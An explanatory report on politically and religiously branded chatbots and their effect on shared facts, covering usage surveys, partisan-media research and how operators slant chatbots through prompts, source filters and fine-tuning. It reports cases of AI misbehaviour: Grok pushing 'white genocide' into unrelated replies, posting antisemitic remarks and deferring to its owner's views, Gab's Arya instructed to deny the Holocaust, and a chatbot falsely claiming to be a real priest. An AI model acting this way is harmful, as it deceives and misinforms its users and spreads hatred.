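# Ideologically branded chatbots and their effect on shared facts

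## Background: chatbots, political slant and shared facts

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out written tasks in ordinary language. About half of American adults now use them. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These are mainstream chatbots, meaning general-purpose products that their makers market to everyone without a declared outlook. Many people see them as leaning left, and some companies use that complaint to sell their own chatbots. An ideologically branded chatbot is one whose maker advertises a political, religious or counter-mainstream outlook as a reason to use it. Examples include Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab.

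The concern about such products is more about facts than opinions. If conservatives and liberals use different chatbots that give them different facts, the two groups could lose part of the shared factual commons, the facts and sources that people accept even when they disagree politically. For example, two people who want opposite immigration policies rely on it when they accept the same count of border arrests.

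Americans' shared base of facts is already weak. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 49% of US adults think it is easy to find factual information, but only 37% think it is easy to know whether information is true. Trust in official sources also changes with the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Only 11% of adults in the same survey used chatbots for news, so chatbots can hardly have caused these shifts, and any effect they have would be additional.

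Most of the research on the question comes from the United States. The country has two dominant parties and openly partisan cable channels, so the findings may not hold in countries with many parties or a strong public broadcaster.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. It builds an answer by repeating this calculation. Developers shape the answers by changing the model itself, through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference feedback, and by changing the text the model works from, through a system prompt, retrieval and memory. Political slant can enter at any of these points.

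In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, including a campaign leaflet for either party. It contains a great deal of information, along with any imbalances in what people have written and in what the developers chose to keep.

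Fine-tuning is further training of this model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. In the next stage, preference feedback, people or other models standing in for them compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. The model learns the judges' tastes along with their judgement, including tastes that nobody wrote down as a rule.

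The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. It might set a tone, forbid a subject or list sources to distrust. It requires no training, so an operator can rewrite it in minutes.

When a chatbot searches the web or a document store for material to use in its answer, a step called retrieval, the results can favour one side without anyone at the company intending it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks current tools probably help candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find (quoted in *'Who should I vote for?'*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

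Memory, which lets a chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations, is the main means of personalisation, in which a chatbot adjusts its answers to information it has or infers about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports that ChatGPT's memory condenses past conversations even when the user never asked it to remember anything. It adds that with memory switched off, a model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. Personalisation can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what it infers they want to hear.

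All this makes slant hard to trace. Most auditors test a model through its API, a programming interface that leaves out the consumer app's instructions and memory, so they are not testing quite what the public uses. A model also words its answer somewhat differently each time it is asked the same question, so one odd answer proves little. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the broadcaster NPR for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources. An outsider who finds a slanted answer can therefore seldom tell whether the training, the instructions or the search results caused it.

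### Fact, value and emphasis

In disputes about chatbot bias, people conflate three things: false statements of fact, stances on contested value questions, and choices of emphasis or sources. If a user asks what the 2017 US tax law did, a chatbot could misstate a provision, judge whether the law was fair, or emphasize some effects and sources over others.

A chatbot might reply that the law cut the federal corporate tax rate to 15%. The law actually cut it from 35% to 21%, so the reply would contain a factual error that anyone can check.

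The chatbot might instead give the correct rate and add that the law was unjust, because a decent tax system taxes the rich more. This is a stance on a value question, so people who agree on every number in the law can still disagree about whether it was just, and more numbers will not settle the disagreement.

Or the answer might contain no errors or opinions, but open with the fact that most households paid less tax, quote the law's sponsors, and mention the larger deficit only in the last line. A rival chatbot could open with the deficit and the bigger gains of high earners, quote the law's critics, and leave the typical household's tax cut to the end. Every sentence in both answers would be true, but the two readers would come away with different impressions of the law.

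False statements, value stances and emphasis do unequal damage to shared facts. A false statement does direct harm if people believe it, while a value stance need not do any, even when many people disagree with it. Emphasis is harder to assess because people who have each learned only true things can end up unable to follow one another's arguments, and a line-by-line fact-check will find nothing to correct. The three can also be hard to tell apart. Economists still dispute how much the corporate tax cut raised wages, so a chatbot that gives a confident answer in either direction hides a disagreement among experts, even though it has not made a plain error.

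Makers of mainstream chatbots mostly try to keep them from giving political verdicts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter and self-described liberal Democrat, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude first refused. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and got voter guides, descriptions of each race and, eventually, a recommendation for mayor. Her own values determined which sources she saw. CITP's audit of ChatGPT just before the November 2026 midterm elections suggests that outright recommendations are rare. Two AI judges found them in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Where answers differed in partisan slant, the difference seemed to come from emphasis, and the audit found no substantial differences in sources or tone. These results are preliminary,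 but they are a reason not to equate bias with falsehood or open endorsement.

A chatbot's slant can be measured or perceived. Measured slant is the political lean found by testing its answers, for example by scoring its replies to a questionnaire. Perceived slant is the lean that readers say they see in the answers. A questionnaire may reveal a lean that ordinary users never encounter because they ask about recipes and spreadsheets. Users may also see a lean in an accurate answer because they dislike the facts. Perceived slant matters more to whether people leave mainstream chatbots, since people act on what they notice. However, a lean that nobody notices may matter just as much to how the answers affect beliefs.

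### What research on partisan media found

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied similar questions about newspapers, cable channels and websites. Their central concept is selective exposure, the tendency to choose sources that agree with what one already believes. Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn tested it in *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009) by showing Americans news headlines under randomly assigned logos of Fox News, CNN, NPR and the BBC. Republicans and conservatives preferred stories labelled Fox and avoided CNN and NPR, while Democrats and liberals did the reverse. The pattern held even for soft subjects such as crime and travel. Because the labels were random, the brand itself must have affected readers' choices, and ideologically branded chatbots rely on the same effect. However, people seem to seek agreement more strongly than they avoid disagreement. R. Kelly Garrett's *Echo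 Chambers Online?* (2009), an experiment with readers of two partisan news sites, found that people were more likely to open a story they expected to support their opinions, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge them.

Andrew Guess, in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), used records of Americans' web browsing and found that most people across the political spectrum had fairly moderate news diets, more mixed than the idea of an echo chamber suggests. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by about half in 2016, and a small group of partisans produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. Television audiences were more divided. Daniel Muise and colleagues, in *Quantifying Partisan News Diets in Web and TV Audiences* (2022), estimated that 17% of Americans were segregated by party through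 television, against roughly 4% online, and that television viewers were several times more likely than online audiences to keep a partisan diet from one month to the next. It is unclear whether chatbot use is more like web browsing or watching television. Users can switch chatbots in a few clicks, as they can websites, but someone who brings every question to one assistant is more like a loyal viewer of one channel.

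### How many people ask chatbots about news and elections

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*, reports the latest figures from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which published them in December from a survey it ran in August. Some 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 3% do so often, 65% never do, and 1% prefer to get news this way. By comparison, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026), another of Pew's December reports, found that seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. Of those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate.

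The most careful recent estimate of chatbot use for election information is smaller still, at 8% of U.S. adults. It comes from Pew's survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, reported in Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to a local news report on the survey, Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the 8% who used chatbots this way, about three-quarters wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read. Four in ten, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

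Other estimates are much higher. CITP compares Pew's 8% with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations, and attributes the range to how pollsters ask the question. Two further surveys show how much the wording can affect the results. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* polled registered voters about their plans for the autumn, while Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* covers political use in general.

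| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Van Green) | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 registered voters, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| NCoC and Carter Center, as reported by CITP | US adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
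| Verasight | 1,000 adults, March 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |

The share is higher when a survey asks about politics in general rather than one election, any use rather than current use, and all AI rather than just chatbots. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain a tariff would count toward Verasight's 40% but not Pew's 8%, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. Pew's figure is the better guide to how many people deliberately consulted a chatbot about the midterms.

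Neither number includes people who read machine-written text without seeking it out. Search engines now place AI summaries above their ordinary results. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) found that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%. Pew's question covered searches on every subject, so it does not show how many people read political summaries. The finding is still relevant to the worry about separate facts, because few people pick a search engine for its politics, and conservatives and liberals who use the same one get their summaries from the same system.

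In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included help with a government form. In these, people used chatbots to get information, draft text and process documents far more often than to state opinions. The conversations came from people who had agreed to release them, tried out models on a comparison site or shared them by public link, so they are not a representative sample. Still, if most political use is practical, many users may rarely see the kind of answer partisans complain about.

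### The chain from slant to separate facts

The fear that branded chatbots will split the factual commons rests on a chain of cause and effect:

1. People perceive mainstream chatbots as slanted against their side.
2. Some of them move to chatbots that suit their politics, so that people of different politics end up with different chatbots (political sorting).
3. The chatbots diverge in the facts they give, because their makers want them to or because each model's training now draws on feedback from one side.
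4. The users' own beliefs about facts diverge in turn.

Each link can fail on its own. People may complain about a chatbot's politics but keep using it because it writes good code or comes free with their phone. They may choose chatbots by party and still get the same unemployment rate from each one, with only the tone changed. Chatbots may disagree about facts while their users, who also get information from television, newspapers and relatives, believe none of them. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next. For example, a survey showing that Republicans distrust ChatGPT does not establish that they have stopped using it.

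The later links can also hold without the earlier ones. By rewriting a system prompt, an owner can change what a chatbot presents as fact before any users have switched. A personalised mainstream chatbot could also give Democrats and Republicans different accounts of the same event without either group changing products.

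## Chatbots sold on a political or religious outlook

People can sort themselves politically among chatbots only if they have rival chatbots to choose from. Since 2023, several American companies have offered alternatives, most of them aimed at conservatives. Their user numbers vary widely. Grok has more than 100 million monthly users, largely because of the social network X, while the few figures available for its smaller rivals are mostly their makers' own claims.

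### The complaint that mainstream chatbots lean left

These products respond to a complaint that began within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, when conservatives circulated screenshots of answers they considered one-sided. In one widely shared pair of screenshots from early 2023, ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, said in April 2023 that he would build a rival called TruthGPT.

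The complaint reached a wider public in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated racially diverse pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of Nazi soldiers. Conservatives took the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

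Republican officials then took up the cause, as Roose describes in the New York Times article *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*. In March 2025 House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers, looking for evidence that the Biden administration had colluded with them to suppress right-wing speech. That July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an investigation into whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI trained their systems to give biased answers about Trump. The two campaigns are hard to reconcile. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that House Republicans, who subpoenaed 16 companies, objected to censorship in AI products, whereas Bailey in effect objected that the companies had not censored their models enough. Later in July Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

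Bailey's evidence was a test in which several chatbots ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is mostly a value judgement, so it cannot show that a chatbot got a fact wrong. Much of the material from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that has monitored the press for liberal bias since 1987, has a similar weakness. The group asks chatbots political questions and publishes the answers it considers slanted. A few hand-picked questions can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a lopsided answer, but not how often.

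More systematic tests give the complaint some support. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in late 2025. Its *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that the mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered at all. Brookings thinks the lean has sometimes been deliberate, but Musk's experience suggests that it can also arise unintentionally. He has complained that liberal bias is "tough to remove, because there is so much woke content on the internet".

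The developers have mostly replied that any political bias is a fault they are trying to fix. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it instructed its reviewers not to favour any political group, and that biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". It also objects to measuring bias with political quizzes, because they rarely resemble what people ask chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built their own tests of political bias. Brookings is not satisfied with these, because outsiders cannot tell how the companies designed them or whether a model could be trained to pass them. Google's Gemini instead refused every question in both of the Brookings quizzes, however often the testers repeated them.

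### Small products aimed at conservatives

The table lists the main political products in order of launch. The last column gives the most recent confirmed sign that each was running.

| Chatbot | Maker | Launch | Advertised outlook | Model | Last confirmed activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIPPR | TUSK | 2023 | Conservative | OpenAI's | Closed in 2023 |
| Grok | xAI, now part of SpaceX | November 2023 | "Truth-seeking" and anti-woke | Its own | November 2026 |
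| Arya | Gab | January 2024 | Right-wing, with an appeal to Christians | Adapted by Gab | Late 2025 |
| Enoch | Brighteon | July 2025 | Against mainstream medicine and media | A small model that can run on a phone | October 2025 |
| Truth Search AI | Trump Media | August 2025 | Part of a "Patriot Economy" | Perplexity's | Late 2025 |

A chatbot that relies on another company's model can be shut down if that company withdraws access, as happened to GIPPR. TUSK, which makes a web browser for conservatives, launched GIPPR in the spring of 2023 and named it after Ronald Reagan, "the Gipper". It ran on OpenAI's technology. Within weeks OpenAI withdrew access, saying that the product broke its usage policies, and GIPPR closed. FreedomGPT, which a small venture capital firm called Age of AI released the same spring, avoided that risk by using Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had adapted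 from one of Meta's. Users could run it on their own computers. FreedomGPT was marketed as unfiltered but declared no position on the issues, so it is a borderline case of ideological branding.

The social network Gab is a haven for far-right users and people banned from other platforms. In early 2023 its chief executive, Andrew Torba, urged fellow Christians to enter an "AI arms race" against ChatGPT. Thalen, in *‘Based AI’*, quotes him as saying every system Gab had tried had a liberal skew. ("Based" is online slang for unapologetically right-wing.) A year later Gab opened a separate platform, Gab AI, where users could choose among 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Gilbert, in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, found that the default character, Arya, had instructions to oppose vaccines and to treat accounts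 of the Holocaust as exaggerated.

Gab also offered left-wing characters. An article excerpted on the blog downes.ca quotes one of them, "Far-Left Helen", describing Gab and Torba as part of an extremist movement that promotes bigotry. Arya is the character that reflects the company's own outlook. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, Torba emailed Gab's users to say that Arya worked this way all the time, "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature", according to the campaign group Blue Square Alliance.

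Nobody outside Gab knows how many people use Arya. Torba claimed that Gab AI was gaining 100,000 users a week and, when a reporter asked for evidence, cited his position as chief executive. The claim looks implausible because the parent network had only an estimated 100,000 active users in 2022, according to Surf Wiki. Gab AI would have had to attract that many every week without spending anything on marketing.

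Enoch comes from Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health site Natural News and the video platform Brighteon. Its outlook is closer to a rejection of official medicine than to any party's programme. The announcement, which the medical sceptics' blog Respectful Insolence (2023) reproduced, promised a store of knowledge about herbs and natural cures beyond the control of "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma". Adams planned to release Enoch in March 2024 but missed the date by more than a year. On its release, Brighteon (2025) advertised it as a "reality-based" engine that beat both ChatGPT and Grok. That October the company announced a second version with "coaches" for wellness and personal finance.

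Enoch's training material is likely to matter more than its slogans. According to Greece Fact Check, an earlier model from the same circle, Neo, was trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. A user who asks such a model about vaccines is therefore likely to get factual claims that doctors reject, not just different values. Enoch's distribution is also unusual. Brighteon says the model has 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which makes it small enough to run on a phone without a connection. One phone company ships devices with it preinstalled. A copy that never goes online keeps whatever errors it had when it was installed, and neither regulators nor the developer can correct it remotely.

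Trump Media & Technology Group, Donald Trump's media company, began publicly testing Truth Search AI on his social network, Truth Social, in August 2025. The company's chief executive, Devin Nunes, said it would make the network more vital to the "Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI search company that also serves the general public, supplies the answers. On Truth Social, however, users may see results from only a narrow set of mostly pro-Trump outlets, according to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025).

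Restricting the sources did little to make the answers conservative. When Brookings put its quiz questions to Truth Search, the tool cited the same handful of outlets every time, yet its answers still came out left of centre. The citations often had little to do with the question. Asked whether the state should fund independent broadcasters, the tool cited one article about public broadcasting along with others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. The links lead to partisan news sites, but the text of the answers seems to reflect Perplexity more than Truth Social. There is also little sign that the tool has become important to its owner, Trump Media. Condon (2026), in *‘Hear it here first’*, reported that the company had tried half a dozen new lines of business to lift its share price, that none had worked, and that it was concentrating on Truth Social and the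 president's posts.

### Grok

Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023, at first only to paying subscribers of X. Musk has promoted it as a rebellious, "anti-woke" seeker of truth. The prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 public offering uses milder language, calling Grok a "truth-seeking" model and defining truth-seeking as the pursuit of what is objectively true, grounded in evidence and logic. Grok fits the definition of an ideologically branded chatbot because its owner offers it as a remedy for the politics of its competitors, although any developer could describe its own product in the prospectus's terms, and Brookings classed Grok with the mainstream chatbots.

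Grok and X, the network that distributes it, now both belong to SpaceX. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's amended prospectus (2026). SpaceX's AI unit became known as SpaceXAI. After Trump asked people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk said in October 2026 that he would rename the unit SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

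About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, out of some 550 million who used Grok or X. The AI features had 89 million users at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). SpaceX counts anyone in the world with an account who has used the service at least once in 30 days, so the total includes people who asked Grok a single question as well as daily users. Growth may have stalled soon afterwards. Barchart cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower, based on data for April and May, that monthly users fell by 5% in the second quarter of 2026.

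Paid subscriptions are a rough measure of how committed these users are. Only 1.9 million of the 117 million, or 1.6%, had one, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Many of Grok's users were therefore probably already on X and found a free chatbot there. According to the analytics firm Apptopia, app data partly support the idea that X brings users to Grok. SpaceX also sells Grok Bot, a separate agent for tasks such as processing invoices. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that it had 800,000 weekly users in October 2026 and that businesses were the fastest-growing group among them. A firm that buys it to handle paperwork is not choosing a political outlook, so Grok's commercial success is weak evidence of demand for anti-woke answers.

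Grok's most distinctive use is answering questions publicly on X. Since March 2025, anyone there has been able to tag the chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true, and everyone can read the reply. By July, 5.8 million accounts had tagged it in more than 44 million posts, according to FCAS (now Blue Square Alliance). That is an average of fewer than eight posts per account over about four months, so most people used it occasionally. Far more people must have read the replies than asked for them.

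Grok's answers do not reliably match its advertising. Roose notes that Grok has told users that humans are changing the climate and that the right is responsible for more political violence than the left. Musk has repeatedly ordered changes after it gave answers he disliked, and in tests Grok's answers have moved to the right on some questions but stayed left of centre on others. A conservative who picks Grok for its reputation may therefore get much the same facts as a ChatGPT user on one subject and quite different ones on another.

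### Religious assistants

Most makers of religious chatbots advertise faithfulness to a tradition and say little about bias in ChatGPT. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, searches a library of Catholic Church documents and cites them in its answers. Text With Jesus, from the same year, uses OpenAI's models to imitate biblical figures. Similar products for Muslims and Hindus include QuranGPT and several called GitaGPT. Bible Chat, one of the largest of these apps, had passed 30 million downloads by September 2025. Downloads overstate regular use, but by that measure a devotional app can reach far more people than Gab.

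Believers can also reject a religious chatbot for getting their religion wrong. In April 2024 the American apologetics group Catholic Answers released "Father Justin", a chatbot in the form of a priest. It told users it was a real priest and offered them absolution. Catholics objected, and within days the group removed its clerical collar and the title "Father". Religious users can check a chatbot's answers against texts they know well, which is harder for someone asking about tariffs or crime rates.

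Religious assistants mostly pose little danger to shared facts. A Catholic and a Muslim who ask about the nature of God expect different answers, but both can accept the same unemployment rate. The risk arises when doctrine includes claims about the physical world or history. A chatbot that gives the earth's age as 6,000 years, for example, contradicts geology. Gab's appeal to Christians is more political, because Gab treats faith and opposition to liberal technology companies as a single cause.

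### The shortage of left-wing brands

The branded chatbots that journalists and researchers have covered are overwhelmingly right-wing. Both openly political products in the Brookings tests were conservative, and no left-wing chatbot has become as well known. Small left-wing ones may well exist, and part of the imbalance may reflect where reporters have looked.

The most likely explanation for the scarcity of progressive chatbots is lack of demand. If mainstream chatbots already lean left, or if liberals simply find their answers unobjectionable, liberals have little reason to want a progressive alternative. Conservatives also had a head start in distribution, because Gab, Truth Social and Brighteon had all gathered audiences who distrusted the large technology companies before launching chatbots.

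Liberals' complaints about AI companies are more about the owners than about the chatbots' answers. Brookings lists several: Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" on Meta's platforms, the plaque on a gold base that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave Trump, and the $40 million Amazon paid for a documentary about Melania Trump. Someone who objects to such gestures might switch chatbots in protest without wanting different facts from the new one. This could change if mainstream chatbots moved to the right, but Brookings found no evidence that any except Grok had done so by late 2025.

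### Chinese chatbots and state rules

Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie also give politically restricted answers, and American critics of biased AI sometimes complain about them too. Roose reports that opponents of biased AI cite both chatbots that seem unwilling to praise Trump and Chinese ones that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. But the Chinese state imposes these restrictions, and the companies do not advertise them to attract customers.

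Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would undermine state power or national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. To test compliance, a 2024 technical standard told developers to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and to make sure it refused at least 95% of them. Developers also needed at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement stops developers from complying by having the model avoid politics altogether.

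State rules and partisan marketing have nearly opposite effects on shared facts. Every licensed chatbot in China works under the same restrictions, so the government's critics and supporters find the same gaps. The public still shares a common body of information, but it is incomplete. Partisan brands leave every fact available somewhere but encourage people to look in different places. Chinese models can also bring their restrictions to users abroad who chose them for price or quality without considering politics.

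Those restrictions are easier to remove abroad than at home, because several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Six months later, Perplexity was supplying the AI answers on Truth Social.

### Niche products and a chatbot inside a social network

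Small branded chatbots and Grok could affect shared facts differently. People have to seek out Arya or Enoch, and those who do probably distrust mainstream sources already. These chatbots may harden their users' beliefs and supply new claims to support them, but they can draw few people away from shared facts. Grok reaches people who came to X to check football scores or to argue, so it can influence users who would never install a partisan app, including some who dislike Musk's politics.

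Grok's size does not mean that it sorts people by their politics, however, because its replies under popular posts on X reach both supporters and opponents of the claims in those posts. Both groups see the same reply, whether it corrects a false rumour or gets something wrong. Grok would split the public only if liberals left X or stopped trusting its replies while conservatives kept relying on them.

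Branded chatbots also differ in who controls the model. TUSK depended on OpenAI's permission, and Truth Social depends on Perplexity for its answers. Such companies can change the name, the instructions and the list of sources, but much of the factual content comes from a supplier that also serves other companies, which limits how far their chatbots drift from mainstream ones. SpaceX controls Grok's training, its instructions and the network where people read its answers, so one owner can change within a day what millions of people see.

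A small company can also reach a large network's audience. Gab runs an account on X that, like Grok, answers anyone who tags it. Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI* reports that the account has produced tens of thousands of replies. That is far fewer than Grok, but many people who see the replies may not know that the chatbot belongs to Gab.

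## How a chatbot is given a political slant

An operator can slant a chatbot by rewriting its system prompt, restricting the sources it searches, fine-tuning the model or choosing the text for pretraining. A new prompt costs almost nothing, while pretraining a leading model costs many millions of dollars. A company that rents its model from a supplier, as Trump Media does from Perplexity, can usually use only the cheaper methods. Mainstream chatbots can also develop an unintended political slant, and researchers disagree about the cause.

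### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt can state an outlook directly. 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompt for one of its optional characters, which included the sentence "You have wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything". Users normally see only the answers, not the prompt. A new prompt affects every conversation at once, and its effect ends when the operator deletes it, because the underlying model stays the same.

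The best-documented examples involve Grok, partly because, according to TechCentral, an embarrassing incident in May 2025 led xAI to promise to publish its prompts. The table lists that year's main changes, based on xAI's statements, reports by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and The Decoder's article *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What Grok then did |
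|---|---|---|
| February | An edit about who spreads misinformation | Left Musk's name out of its answers |
| 14 May | An unauthorised order to give a specific response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations |
| About 4–7 July | Published lines telling it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Said the left had been linked to more political violence than the right |
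| Late on 7 July | A code update that revived discarded instructions | Posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler |
| 11 July | New lines telling it to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | Moved right on many political questions |
| 15 July | A return to the earlier permission for "politically incorrect" answers | |

xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 one morning in May, in breach of company policy. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributed the change to an employee. When a user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then wrote a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. VentureBeat found xAI's explanation vague on the technical details. The most likely cause is that the new instruction in the prompt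 preceded every question and the model applied it to all of them.

The July incident involved two sets of instructions. Since May, Grok's published prompt had included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025). The line about politically incorrect claims was an obvious possible cause, because xAI added it shortly before the antisemitic posts and later removed it (The Irish Times, 2025). A former employee told the newspaper that staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing.

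xAI itself blamed different lines. In a statement covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said the discarded instructions had been live for 16 hours. It then experimented to find out which of them had done the damage, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced its conclusions. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. A third asked it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

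None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any policy, and whoever wrote them probably just wanted livelier replies. But an instruction to match the tone of a post still applies when the post is hateful. xAI found that Grok had reinforced hate speech already in a thread, and that the demand for engaging replies had sometimes led it to ignore its "core values". The prompts xAI had published did not help outsiders foresee this. Willison found that none of them contained the line about offending people.

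A slant can also appear without any instruction. Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and should align itself with the company (Willison, 2025). xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". It called this a stopgap and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025).

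The New York Times tried to measure the prompts' effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used at some point, according to The Decoder. By the 11 July version, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, though answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, xAI's first fix after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply left, and another update reversed this within days.

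Some of the changed answers were about facts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt but named the left under the early July prompt. Brookings attributes Grok's rightward shift mostly to fine-tuning, but the newspaper's test suggests that prompts alone can produce much of it, since a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave answers close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

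Prompts are less effective at giving a chatbot a consistent outlook. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 personas such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. The tone of its answers changed a great deal, but the underlying ideology shifted less coherently. A user who gives a chatbot a partisan prompt may therefore overestimate how much its views have changed.

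### A restricted list of sources

An operator can also limit which sites a chatbot searches. The user sees a normal answer with links, but the links all go to outlets the operator likes. This requires no training, though the operator needs a search system it can filter.

The filter should matter most for recent events, because the model learned nothing about them in pretraining and relies almost entirely on the retrieved articles. The filter has much less effect on questions the model can answer from its training, which probably explains why Truth Search's quiz answers were left of centre despite its conservative sources.

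An operator can get a similar effect without blocking any site by telling the model how to treat what it finds. The July prompt asked Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but also to assume that the media's subjective views were biased. A user looking at the list of links would see a variety of sources, but not that the model had been told to discount some of their content.

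### Fine-tuning on partisan text

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the slant remains even if someone removes the system prompt. The best-known early examples came from David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. He had found that ChatGPT's answers leaned left, and in February 2023 he fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to lean roughly the opposite way. He named it RightWingGPT, half in jest. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his description of the model, which he designed to favour traditional families, low taxes, military intervention and giving up some civil liberties for security.

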